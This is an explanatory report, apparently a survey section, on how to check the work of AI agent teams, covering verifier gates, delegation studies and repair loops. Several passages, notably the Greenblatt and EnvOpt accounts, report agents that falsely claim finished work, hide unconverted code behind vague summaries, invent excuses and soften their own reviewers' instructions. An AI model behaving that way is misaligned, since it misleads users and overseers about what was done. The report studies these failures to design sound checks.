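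Judges can do well from a record alone if it shows the outcome. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judges of phone agents worked from screenshots and were right in 88% to 95% of cases on three benchmarks. Some of their errors involved changes that did not appear on screen. For desktop software, *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that a program reading the application's exact state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge that chose which screenshots to inspect agreed on 95. The screenshot judge could miss that an agent had typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two separate cells.

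### Reviewers who believe the write-up

A reviewer can also believe the agent's account of the work despite having access to the work itself. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on hard tasks, often for long periods without supervision. The agents tended to stop early, claim they had finished and play down problems.

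In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start other work while it waits for a result. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. All the existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the agent called the work an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, the agent said it had not.

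Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped, but Greenblatt noticed several recurring problems. When the working agent started the reviewer itself, the instructions it gave sometimes made the review much less critical. Write-ups of the work convinced reviewers that the agent had achieved things it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it and described what form it might take. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that involved cheating got less done but looked better.

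This is one researcher's experience, without a controlled comparison or failure rates. Greenblatt chose tasks that were unusually hard to check, and the models are no longer current. In April, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. OverclaimBench found that newer models still misreport long reviews, but it did not test how easily such reports persuade a reviewer.

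If Greenblatt's observations hold more widely, the lead should not brief the verifier. Even a lead that passes on the user's request word for word could ask for a quick confirmation instead of a search for faults. The harness should give the verifier the user's messages and a standing instruction that the developer wrote before the run. That instruction should tell the verifier to distrust the team's descriptions and should list ways of faking this kind of work. For the shop, these might include copying only a sample of orders or typing the expected totals into the report page.

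The verifier should also inspect the work before it reads the lead's write-up. It still needs to read the write-up, because the user will rely on it. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two agents that failed to deliver some audio clips. One admitted this and the other claimed to have delivered them, but both received full reward because the verifier checked only the final state.

The verdict should go directly to the harness. Greenblatt let an agent stop only after it printed a sentence confirming that it had completed a checklist, and the agent sometimes printed the sentence when it hadn't. When reviewers found missing work, agents invented time limits or called it future work, and the reviewers often accepted these excuses. A gate can avoid this by letting the lead agent answer a rejection only with repaired work or new evidence.

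### A verifier that sets its terms before seeing the work

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that follows several of these principles. It receives the task, a record of the run, the agent's final answer, the files the agent left behind and, if available, a snapshot from before the run. Six model roles then work as follows:

1. An extractor turns the agent's work into a graph of claims, showing which claims depend on others. It does this before any checks run.
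2. A compiler writes the conditions for accepting the result. It sees only the task and basic information about the starting state, so the agent's account cannot make the task look smaller than it was.
3. A critic looks for flaws in those conditions.
4. For each condition, another role proposes a way to check it, such as running a test or inspecting a file.
5. An executor runs the check and saves the evidence.
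6. A reviewer decides whether the check was sound and the evidence sufficient, and can order the check to run again.

Let φ₁, …, φₘ be the conditions for task T. The critic searches for a possible final state, s, that exposes one of two faults:

- too weak: s meets all of φ₁, …, φₘ but does not satisfy T
- too strict: s satisfies T but fails some φⱼ

For the shop, the condition "the new database contains orders" is too weak, because a database with one order would meet it. The condition "the new tables have the same names as the old ones" is too strict, because the shop did not ask for the names to match.

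Ordinary program code, not a model, computes the verdict:

| Verdict | When the system gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds, on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every check that ran succeeded, but the system had no way to run at least one |
| Unverified | A check crashed, a review failed, or the only evidence is the record of the run |
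| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a required condition does not hold |

However convincing the transcript, the system does not mark a result as verified until at least one check has examined the delivered work itself. *Veritas* describes a similar rule for verifiers that a model writes before any attempt exists. Under that rule, if comparing the starting and final states can settle a requirement, the transcript cannot override that comparison, because an agent can easily write that it cancelled a booking without doing so.

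### How well it chose, and what it added

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each task, the verifier had to choose the best of five runs. The choice mattered in only 36 tasks, because every run had passed the official tests in 50 and none had in three. The system picked a passing run in 30 of those 36, while a verifier that used the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, but only scored transcripts did so in 24. Over all 89 tasks, the system picked a passing run in 80 and the transcript-only verifier in 74.

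The transcript scorer's developers had reported about 78 out of 89 on the same runs with a different model and scoring method, so the advantage over the best published result is about two tasks. When runs tied for first place, Sun and colleagues also gave credit if any of them had passed. Deciding whether a single result is good enough, as a gate must, is harder than choosing among five runs, and the selection test does not measure how often the system would accept a bad result.

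A second test was closer to a gate. An agent with the same model worked on three benchmarks, once alone and once with the verifier, which checked claims during the work and returned counterexamples. On the first two benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop before verification was complete had to continue, up to three times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
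| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding inputs that crash flawed software) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and six only without it. Some of these differences are luck, because each task ran once in each condition. The verifier also made the work take about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that used the same amount of computing in another way. In the selection test, an agent's run took about three minutes, while verifying it took tens of minutes. All of these tests involved single agents, so they don't show how well the system would find faults in a team's combined work.

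### End-to-end, property and differential tests

Most developers can get execution evidence more easily from tests that run as ordinary software. Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of test in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. The Claude Code team has Claude write and review about 90% of its code, so people cannot check everything themselves.

| Kind of test | How it works | In the shop's case |
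|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Takes the running system through everything a user would do | Place an order, pay, and find it on the report page with the right total in euros |
| Property | Generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks a rule | Copying any order and reading it back gives the same order, and copying it twice creates no duplicate |
| Differential | Gives the old and new systems the same inputs and compares the results | Ask both databases for the number and total value of orders in each year |

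Osmani would choose end-to-end tests if a team could have only one kind. A unit test, which checks a small piece of code in isolation, can pass while the feature is broken, because the test doesn't cover the whole task and the agent that wrote it didn't consider the whole task either. Unit tests are therefore better suited to checking individual parts, and end-to-end tests to the gate that the combined work must pass. Greenblatt found that agents were reluctant to run end-to-end tests and did them badly even when asked, so the harness may have to require them.

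Property tests can catch mistakes in cases that nobody thought of. An agent that didn't handle refunds in the copy program will probably leave them out of its tests too, but a generator that produces orders with negative totals may expose the mistake. Someone still has to state the rule and make sure that the generator covers such orders.

Differential tests are especially useful for a migration like the shop's because the old system supplies the expected answers. If the lead's brief asked only for recent orders, the yearly counts from the old and new systems would differ, and the test would reveal the missing orders even if its author had never seen the shop's request. Osmani recommends testing with random inputs or a sample of real traffic, and keeping a list of approved differences between the two systems' behavior.

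### Why tests still need the original task

The shop wants totals in euros, so some differences between the old and new report pages are correct. If the lead lists the acceptable differences, it may include the missing orders because it believes the shop wanted only recent ones, and the test would then pass. Whoever approves the differences needs the shop's original wording to tell a requested change from a mistake.

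Defenders of a whole-task gate are therefore right that execution evidence cannot replace the original task. Tests that check φ₁, …, φₘ establish that the work satisfies T only if those conditions cover everything T requires. None of the three tests in the table measures downtime, for example, so someone has to read the request, notice the five-minute limit and add a test for it.

Sun and colleagues describe a case in which reading the task exposed a fault that the official tests had missed. An agent had to write a fast program that takes a matrix A (a grid of numbers) and finds its largest eigenvalue, λ, and a matching eigenvector, v. The task stated that the two sides of the equation Av = λv had to agree to within a small tolerance. The official tests checked one random matrix of each size and accepted the program. The verifier compiled its condition from the task, tried 4,083 matrices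 and found a two-by-two one for which the program failed:

Av = (5.44 × 10²³, 0.53), but λv = (5.44 × 10²³, 0)

The program had lost a small number when rounding a very large one. The agent's own stress test had already exposed a failure of this kind, but the agent delivered the code anyway.

Some requirements also concern how an agent works, which the final state may not show. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. Some tasks came with extra instructions, such as checking a condition before acting or reporting in a set format. Among failed attempts at those tasks, 30.6% broke an instruction but passed every check of the final state and the reply, so a gate using only those checks would have accepted them. The share is high partly because the tasks' writers chose instructions that a strong model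 had failed to follow.

A stronger model does not necessarily read the task better. When Sun and colleagues reran some of the cases their verifier had got wrong, using GPT-5.6-terra in place of GPT-5.6-luna, the stronger model corrected errors in finding and judging evidence. But both models rejected a correct video program because it imported a standard module that the task had not listed. Both also approved a faulty database recovery because they had taken the expected contents from the database that the agent had repaired.

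## The case for splitting less and letting the lead check

Gates, part checks and execution tests are meant to catch faults after a lead has split a task. A fourth group of developers would rather not split it. If one agent does the shop's whole migration, it has the words "all past orders" in its context when it writes the copy program, so there is no brief to misstate them as "recent orders". The same agent decides how to store the totals and writes the page that displays them, so it is less likely to show €1,999 for an order of €19.99. These developers still want the work checked, but by the agent that holds the whole request. They would add a separate verifier only if it found enough extra faults to justify running it.

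The earlier ten-part example shows how much depends on that check. A team whose split was faithful 80% of the time succeeded 48% of the time without part checks and 72% with them. One agent that did all ten parts as reliably as the team did without checks, and never misread the task, would succeed 60% of the time, which is better than the unchecked team but worse than the checked one. If the agent also repaired four in five of its own errors, it would succeed 90% of the time.

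### Anthropic's advice to remove subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to fold many of their subagents back into the main agent. These include routers (which decide where to send a request), planners and subject specialists. The main agent instead gets "skills", sets of instructions that it loads only when needed. In comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with skills frequently gave better results than either a team of subagents or one agent with a single huge prompt, and often cost less and responded faster. One company had about a dozen specialists behind its customer-facing agent, which slowed replies and made their style hard to keep consistent.

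Anthropic blames such designs partly on company structure, because each department builds its own subagent and the system ends up copying the organisation chart. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report on the article, adds that each department tests its own part while nobody measures the overall result. The report mentions a customer whose single agent ran about twice as fast as its previous team of agents. Anthropic does not name the customers, so outsiders can't check these comparisons.

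The article still supports using subagents when work can run in parallel, when a context is so full that results measurably worsen, or when an agent has trouble with too many tools or conflicting instructions. Anthropic also says subagents do verification well. Its advice therefore applies to subagents that do or direct the work, so a developer could follow it and still use a separate verifier for the whole task.

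That verifier might not stay useful as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these can become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Developers who add a verifier because their model stops early should likewise test whether the verifier still finds problems after they change models.

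### Where extra agents raised the score

Samway and colleagues measured what teams gain at each stage of a software project. Their 200 program-rebuilding tasks came from ProgramBench, which scores the results with hidden tests. In three of the arrangements, the lead could delegate only planning, only implementation or only verification, and did the other stages itself. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the lead waited for its subagents to finish:

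| Arrangement | Score (0–100) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no special instructions | 52.1 | $0.24 |
| One agent told to plan, implement, then verify | 57.7 | $0.38 |
| Team with minimal instructions | 61.8 | $1.28 |
| Subagents only plan | 63.4 | $1.12 |
| Subagents only implement | 59.6 | $0.78 |
| Subagents only verify | 60.0 | $1.07 |
| Subagents help with all three stages | 63.1 | $2.29 |

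Teams free to delegate at any stage scored higher than single agents with comparable instructions, but cost three to seven times as much. Teams that delegated only planning scored as well as those that delegated all three stages, at half the cost. The planning work they delegated was mostly investigation. Subagents ran the original program, observed its behaviour and reported to the lead, which turned their reports into a plan. The lead still made the decisions, so this does not contradict Anthropic's advice to remove planners.

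Giving a single agent better instructions cost much less than using a team. Instructions to work in three phases, ending with a deliberate search for faults, raised the agent's score by 5.6 points for 14 cents. A team with minimal instructions scored 9.7 points higher than the uninstructed agent for an extra $1.04. The three-phase instructions also covered planning and implementation, so the search for faults may explain only part of the improvement.

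The leads that kept working while their subagents ran sometimes ended the task early or acted on partial results, which lowered their teams' scores. With minimal instructions, these teams averaged 55.9 and cost more than twice as much as a single agent with the three-phase instructions, which scored 57.7.

The advantage of delegating only planning depends on the model and the task. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, delegating all three stages scored about three points higher than delegating planning alone. On Commit0-Lite, delegating implementation was the best single-stage choice in eight of ten settings. Agents there receive a library's file layout and its tests, so they have little left to discover. That benchmark has only 16 tasks, so the differences are uncertain.

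### The lead's final check and delegated verifiers

When subagents only planned, the lead checked the finished program alone. Its instructions were to build it from a clean state and test it against the requirements in normal, boundary and failure cases. When subagents only verified, the lead wrote the whole program. The subagents then looked for faults in separate areas without editing anything, and the lead reproduced and fixed what they found.

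Samway and colleagues compare arrangements by the points gained for each extra dollar. If R is the average score and C the total cost of the benchmark, the efficiency of an arrangement is

η = (R_team − R_single) / (C_team − C_single)

Compared with the single agent given the three-phase instructions, delegated verification added 2.3 points and cost $0.69 more per task, or about $138 over 200 tasks. That is roughly 1.7 points per $100, compared with 3.8 for delegated planning. Verifiers that used the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna left the score almost unchanged.

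Adding verifiers soon stopped helping. In a separate test with a Sol lead and a fixed number of Luna subagents, the score was higher with four verifiers than with two, but 1.1 points lower with sixteen than with four, a drop that could be chance. As the number of verifiers grew, each received a shorter brief and ran the original program less often, falling from 8.1 times to 4.7. With four verifiers, the lead made the most corrections in response to their reports.

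In the same test, the lead ran the original program only five or six times after the last subagent had reported, whether it was combining the work of two implementers or sixteen. A lead that checks its own team's work therefore needs instructions, or a rule in the harness, that make it check more when there is more work.

These results are weaker evidence against a whole-task gate than they may seem. The verifiers worked from briefs the lead had written and could only report faults, not stop the lead from finishing. Samway and colleagues didn't test a team that delegated planning and verification but left implementation to the lead, so nobody knows whether verifiers would have improved the best arrangement.

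Some developers delegate the coding but have the main model review it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, has cheaper models write code, which the main model reviews before saving it to the project. The main model also handles design, auditing and anything else that needs judgement. Willison reports that this seems to work well and uses less of the main model's allowance. On ProgramBench, however, a Sol lead with Luna implementers scored 56.4 and cost at least $0.43 per task, which was both worse and more expensive than Sol working alone with the three-phase instructions. The lead's integration and review did not make up for the weaker code.

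### One sentence in place of a team

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied the subagents built into OpenAI's Codex. A single agent and an agent allowed to delegate each attempted the same 60 randomly chosen tasks, 30 from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, in which agents build a Python library from a written specification. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after four hours.

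Subagents raised the average share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent with the same budget did as well or better. The gains are also uncertain, because two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. More than half of the largest gain, 4.7 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, came from a single task.

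Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a similar result for Vibe Code Bench, another coding test. Teams with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. Vals AI suggests considering higher reasoning effort instead of a team.

Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on the hard ProgramBench tasks and looked for the reason. On *atlas*, a task to rebuild a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while an agent with subagents reached 77%. Lyu and colleagues then told a single agent to try every part of the original program before writing any code, record how the program behaved, and check each recorded behaviour before finishing. That agent reached 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone without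 this instruction, and subagents added only two points.

Across sixteen hard tasks, the average results were:

| Model | Single agent | Gain with subagents | Gain with the instruction to probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. However, much of the instruction's average gain came from a few tasks like *atlas*. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. With the newest model, a single agent already worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be why neither the instruction nor subagents added much.

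An agent told to check its work also needs something to compare it with. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no original program to run, Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to check every example in the specification. It scored lower on all four than an agent without this instruction, while subagents raised the score by 6 to 10 points on three of them. The shop's old order system could serve as the original program for checking past orders and totals, but it could not show how long the switch to the new system would take.

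### Scores and false acceptances

These studies measure the average quality of the final work, but none measures how often someone accepts unfinished work. Suppose two teams each attempt ten migrations. One completes nine and makes no progress on the tenth, while the other gets 90% of the way through all ten. Both average 90%, but if each team reports every migration as finished, the first makes one false claim and the second makes ten.

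Lyu and colleagues note that almost no run on ProgramBench's hard tasks met the benchmark's official standard for a solved task. Most agents that declared such a task complete were therefore wrong by that standard, with or without subagents. A gate that rejected all of those programs would have prevented nearly every false acceptance without changing any scores. A study that compares only scores would show the gate as extra work with no benefit.

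The scores also don't measure what agents told the user. An agent that stops at 47% and lists what is missing harms the user less than one that stops at 77% and claims to have finished.

### Which tasks are worth splitting

The coding results do not carry over to every kind of work. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, describe a run as a network of steps. Step t depends on an earlier step i if removing step i from the agent's history would make its action at step t noticeably worse:

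Q(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ without xᵢ) < Q(aₜ | oₜ, Hₜ) − δ

Here Q is the expected value of the action aₜ, oₜ is the agent's latest observation, Hₜ is its history, xᵢ is the earlier step and δ is a threshold. A link between two steps is a "bridge" if cutting it would divide the network in two. A bridge is a good place to split because only one earlier step has to cross it.

A clean split reduces how much text agents reread. Suppose a run has 100 steps of equal size, and the agent rereads its whole history at each step. It then reads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 steps' worth of text. If a bridge divides the run into halves of 50 steps, each half reads 1,225. The second half must also reread the one step it depends on, at most 50 times, so the total is at most 2,500. This assumes that the lead knows where the bridge is and that the harness does not compress the history.

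Yuan and colleagues tested a single agent, three existing methods for organising teams, and SAIGE, their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Existing team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (building a code library) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
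| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

All three existing methods did worse than a single agent on the coding tasks, but most did better on research and everyday tasks. Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridges in the coding runs, which fits this pattern. However, Lyu and colleagues found a small gain on NL2Repo with Codex's own subagents, so a team's results depend on how it splits the work as well as on the task.

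Splitting helped on AgentIF-OneDay, but more splitting lowered the score. SAIGE scored 71.8 with up to four agents and 64.0 with up to six. With up to four agents and three levels of delegation instead of one, it scored 63.2. Predicting a bridge where there wasn't one was especially harmful, because a subagent could wait for information that never arrived. A lead that is unsure whether two parts are separate should therefore keep them together.

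Lyu and colleagues describe what can happen when a lead separates parts that depend on each other. A team was rebuilding the Lua programming language, with the lead writing the core and subagents writing nine standard libraries. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided that access. A version built by a single agent passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those tests needed the missing access.

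The shop's schema, data copy and report page are also closely connected, so one agent should probably do all three. Reviewing hundreds of separate files is different. In OverclaimBench, agents that had to delegate read more of the files than agents that had to work alone.

### Can a lead check its own work?

A lead that misunderstood the task will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. Leaving the task with one agent avoids briefs that might distort the request, but it also means that no other agent reads the request.

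Evidence from Lyu and colleagues supports this objection. They read 17 runs in which a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked on hard tasks, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On a database tool, the agent's tests had never connected to a database. In longer runs, agents often broke working features with a late edit. In 14 of 15 such cases in team runs, the agent tested the program after the edit but never tried an input that the edit had broken.

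In one of those runs, a team was rebuilding a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The lead added a check that wrongly rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, a pattern found in every line that imports another file. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and none failed. Over the whole run, 138 hidden tests stopped passing while only the lead was editing. For 137 of them, the lead's broad re-check showed no difference from the original program.

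Supporters of self-checking can reply that a separate verifier is not necessarily independent either. It may share the lead's blind spots if it uses the same model, and it can be too easy to satisfy if the agent under review briefs it. These are good reasons to avoid a badly arranged verifier, but they do not show that the lead would find the faults itself.

Starting a fresh session is a way to get a second look with less compute. Lyu and colleagues took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and compared two ways to continue. The agent either resumed its old conversation or started from the same code with an empty conversation, then began a new conversation every three hours. The fresh sessions made faster progress during the first hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one.

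In that case, the task was to rebuild a tool that displays differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and passed no additional tests in the next six hours. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried many of the program's options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The old conversation had apparently narrowed what the resumed agent thought was left to do.

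A fresh session can still repeat the model's usual mistakes, and no one independent checks the edits it makes to the program. A harness could reduce the second problem by giving the session the user's exact request and read-only access to the work, and by letting it refuse to mark the task complete. The session would then be a whole-task verifier, and the developer would have a check before acceptance without splitting the task.

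## What a mistaken or gameable verifier does to the gate

A fresh session that has the user's words and can refuse to mark a task complete will still make mistakes. If it accepts unfinished work, the user gets a false report of completion that appears to have been checked. If it refuses finished work, the lead may damage that work while trying to repair it. The value of a gate depends on how often each mistake happens and what the agents do afterwards.

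### How accurate the verifier has to be

Let p be the share of a team's integrated outputs that are correct. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output, and b the probability that it refuses a correct one. The gate lets through (1 − p)a wrong outputs and p(1 − b) correct ones, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + p(1 − b))

Suppose that p = 0.6, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Of 100 migrations, 40 are wrong and the verifier accepts 8 of them. The other 60 are correct and it accepts 54. Of the 62 accepted migrations, 8 are wrong, or 12.9%, compared with 40% without a gate. The verifier refuses 38 migrations, and about one in six of those was correct. Other values give different results:

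| p | a | b | Wrong share of accepted outputs | Outputs refused | Correct share of refused outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12.9% | 38% | 15.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 27.0% | 26% | 23.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.0% | 50% | 60.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 17% | 52.9% |

A gate reduces the share of wrong work only if the verifier accepts wrong outputs less often than correct ones, which means a < 1 − b. The difference between these two rates, J = 1 − a − b, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin, as in the third row. A verifier with a J just above 0 helps only slightly.

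Refusing good work also has a cost. If accepting a wrong output costs L and refusing a correct one costs D, then, leaving aside the cost of running the verifier, a gate is worthwhile when

(1 − p)(1 − a)L > p·b·D

In the first row, this holds unless a false rejection does more than 5.3 times as much harm as a false acceptance. In the last row, it holds only if a false acceptance does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a false rejection. This favours the developers who would split the work less. If one agent working alone gets 90% of tasks right, most of the verifier's rejections are mistakes, and the gate is worth keeping only where wrong work does real damage, such as losing a year of the shop's orders.

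Real verifiers can do much worse than the 20% false acceptance rate in this example. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested something close to a whole-task gate for small tasks. Three Claude 5.5 models received the exact text of a software issue and a proposed patch, and could run code. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst, Haiku 5.5 at low effort, accepted 78%.

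Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 59% of wrong patches and refused 9% of correct ones. In this project, 16.7% of the patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong by the stricter tests. With the reviewers' average error rates, the formula gives 11.4% wrong among the patches accepted after review, a small improvement. The reviewers' true rate of accepting wrong patches may be lower, because the stricter tests may have demanded more than the issue asked for in 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review gate, so the result runs against their commercial interest.

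Verifiers can also be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but refused 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). In 168 reviews, it replaced the submitted program with its own corrected version and ran only that version. A verifier with read-only access to the submitted work could not do this.

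The two studies used different models and programs, and their false acceptance rates range from zero to 78%. A developer therefore can't take a and b from published research and has to measure them on outputs like the team's own, including some with known faults.

### Submitting the same work again

A lead that gets a refusal can simply submit the same output again. If the verifier's errors are independent each time, a wrong output passes at least once in K attempts with probability

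1 − (1 − a)ᴷ

With a = 0.2 and three attempts, this is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. If the team in the first row of the table submitted every output up to three times without changing it, 24.6% of the accepted outputs would be wrong, nearly twice the share with one attempt.

The harness can block rechecks of an unchanged output, but a trivial edit would get around that rule. A safer rule requires new evidence for each failed requirement, such as a query that finds the shop's missing orders.

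When the gate requires two independent acceptances, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls to 3.2%, but the gate now refuses 19% of correct outputs. The second verifier changes nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first.

### When repair damages correct work

Most gates send refused work back for repair, which can help when the refusal is reliable. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Without feedback, ten models completed 51% of the chains on average. When the models were told "verification failed" after each request that failed hidden tests, and had one attempt at repair, they completed 59%. But the share of chains in which a test that had passed later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

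Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. This supports returning the failed requirement and the evidence to the lead instead of just "reject". The models could not have written such reliable messages themselves, since they were right only 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct.

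A less reliable verifier also sends correct work back for repair. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe VRR-Stop, a method for deciding when to stop repairing. It uses the verifier's two error rates, a and b, and two probabilities for the repairer:

- α: a repair makes wrong work correct
- β: a repair makes correct work wrong

If Q is the share of outputs that are correct, then after one round in which the repairer changes every output, the share is

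Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

The verifier accepts a share A = a + (1 − a − b)Q of the work, where Q is the share that is correct, a is the rate at which it accepts wrong work, and b is the rate at which it rejects correct work. If a and b are fixed and the verifier is better than chance, A falls when Q falls. But repairs can make wrong work look more convincing, which raises a. Suppose Q falls from 0.7 to 0.6 while a rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and b stays at 0.1. Acceptance then rises from 69% to 74%, and anyone watching only the acceptance rate will think the work is improving.

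VRR-Stop asks the verifier for eight verdicts on each version and uses them to estimate q, the probability that the current version is correct. The expected gain from another repair is (1 − q)α − qβ, so repairing is worthwhile only while

q < α / (α + β)

If repairs fix 30% of wrong outputs (α = 0.3) and spoil 10% of correct ones (β = 0.1), the limit is 0.75. With the error rates from the first row of the table, work that has been refused once has a 16% chance of being correct. That is below the limit, so the lead should repair it. If repairs instead fix 10% of wrong outputs and spoil 80% of correct ones, the limit falls to 0.11, and the lead should leave the same work unrepaired. VRR-Stop would then deliver the current version. A gate should also stop the repairs, but it should still refuse the work, because a 16% chance of being correct is too low to accept.

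Wu and colleagues tested the method with small, older models, mostly on short problems. In their "stress" settings, the repair prompt did not fit the task. These are some of the results, as percentages of final answers that were correct:

| Setting | Verifier's J | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, favourable | 0.39 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
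| Qwen-3B, stress | 0.46 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B, stress | 0.18 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.03 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

In the Qwen stress setting, VRR-Stop scored 60.6 points higher than five forced repairs, but only 2.2 points higher than no repair, a difference that was not significant. The forced repairs continued even after the verifier had accepted an answer, which a gate would not do. Stopping once most of the eight verdicts were "accept" scored 69.0%. Across all seven settings, VRR-Stop beat no repair in two, matched it in two and did worse in three.

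In the Llama result, the verdicts carried almost no information, so VRR-Stop could not estimate the error rates and kept repairing good answers. The fallback, VRR-Guard, doesn't need those estimates. It keeps the best version so far unless a new one gets at least five more "accept" verdicts out of eight, and it never scored more than two points below making no repairs. An agent team could use such a rule without much preparation, whereas VRR-Stop needs up to 300 labelled examples of work before and after repair, which few teams doing one-off migrations will have.

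Stronger models can also damage good work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs written by GPT-5.5, fixing 26 that failed and breaking 5 that worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. A reviewer's changes can do more damage when more of the original work is already correct.

### The price of checking every action

A verifier can also check actions before the agent carries them out. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,970 runs of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using two fairly small models. A plain agent acted directly, while in the strictest alternative a verifier with the company's rules could block an action and send it back for revision. A run counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule, such as the requirement to check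 a customer's identity before changing an order.

| Model and domain | Success, plain agent | Success, with verifier | Safe success, plain agent | Safe success, with verifier | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
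| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The verifier found many violations, but in nearly 85% of interventions the agent failed to find a permitted alternative. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success by two points, and raising it to 80 added nothing more. Safe success stayed near zero. After three refusals in a row, the harness carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

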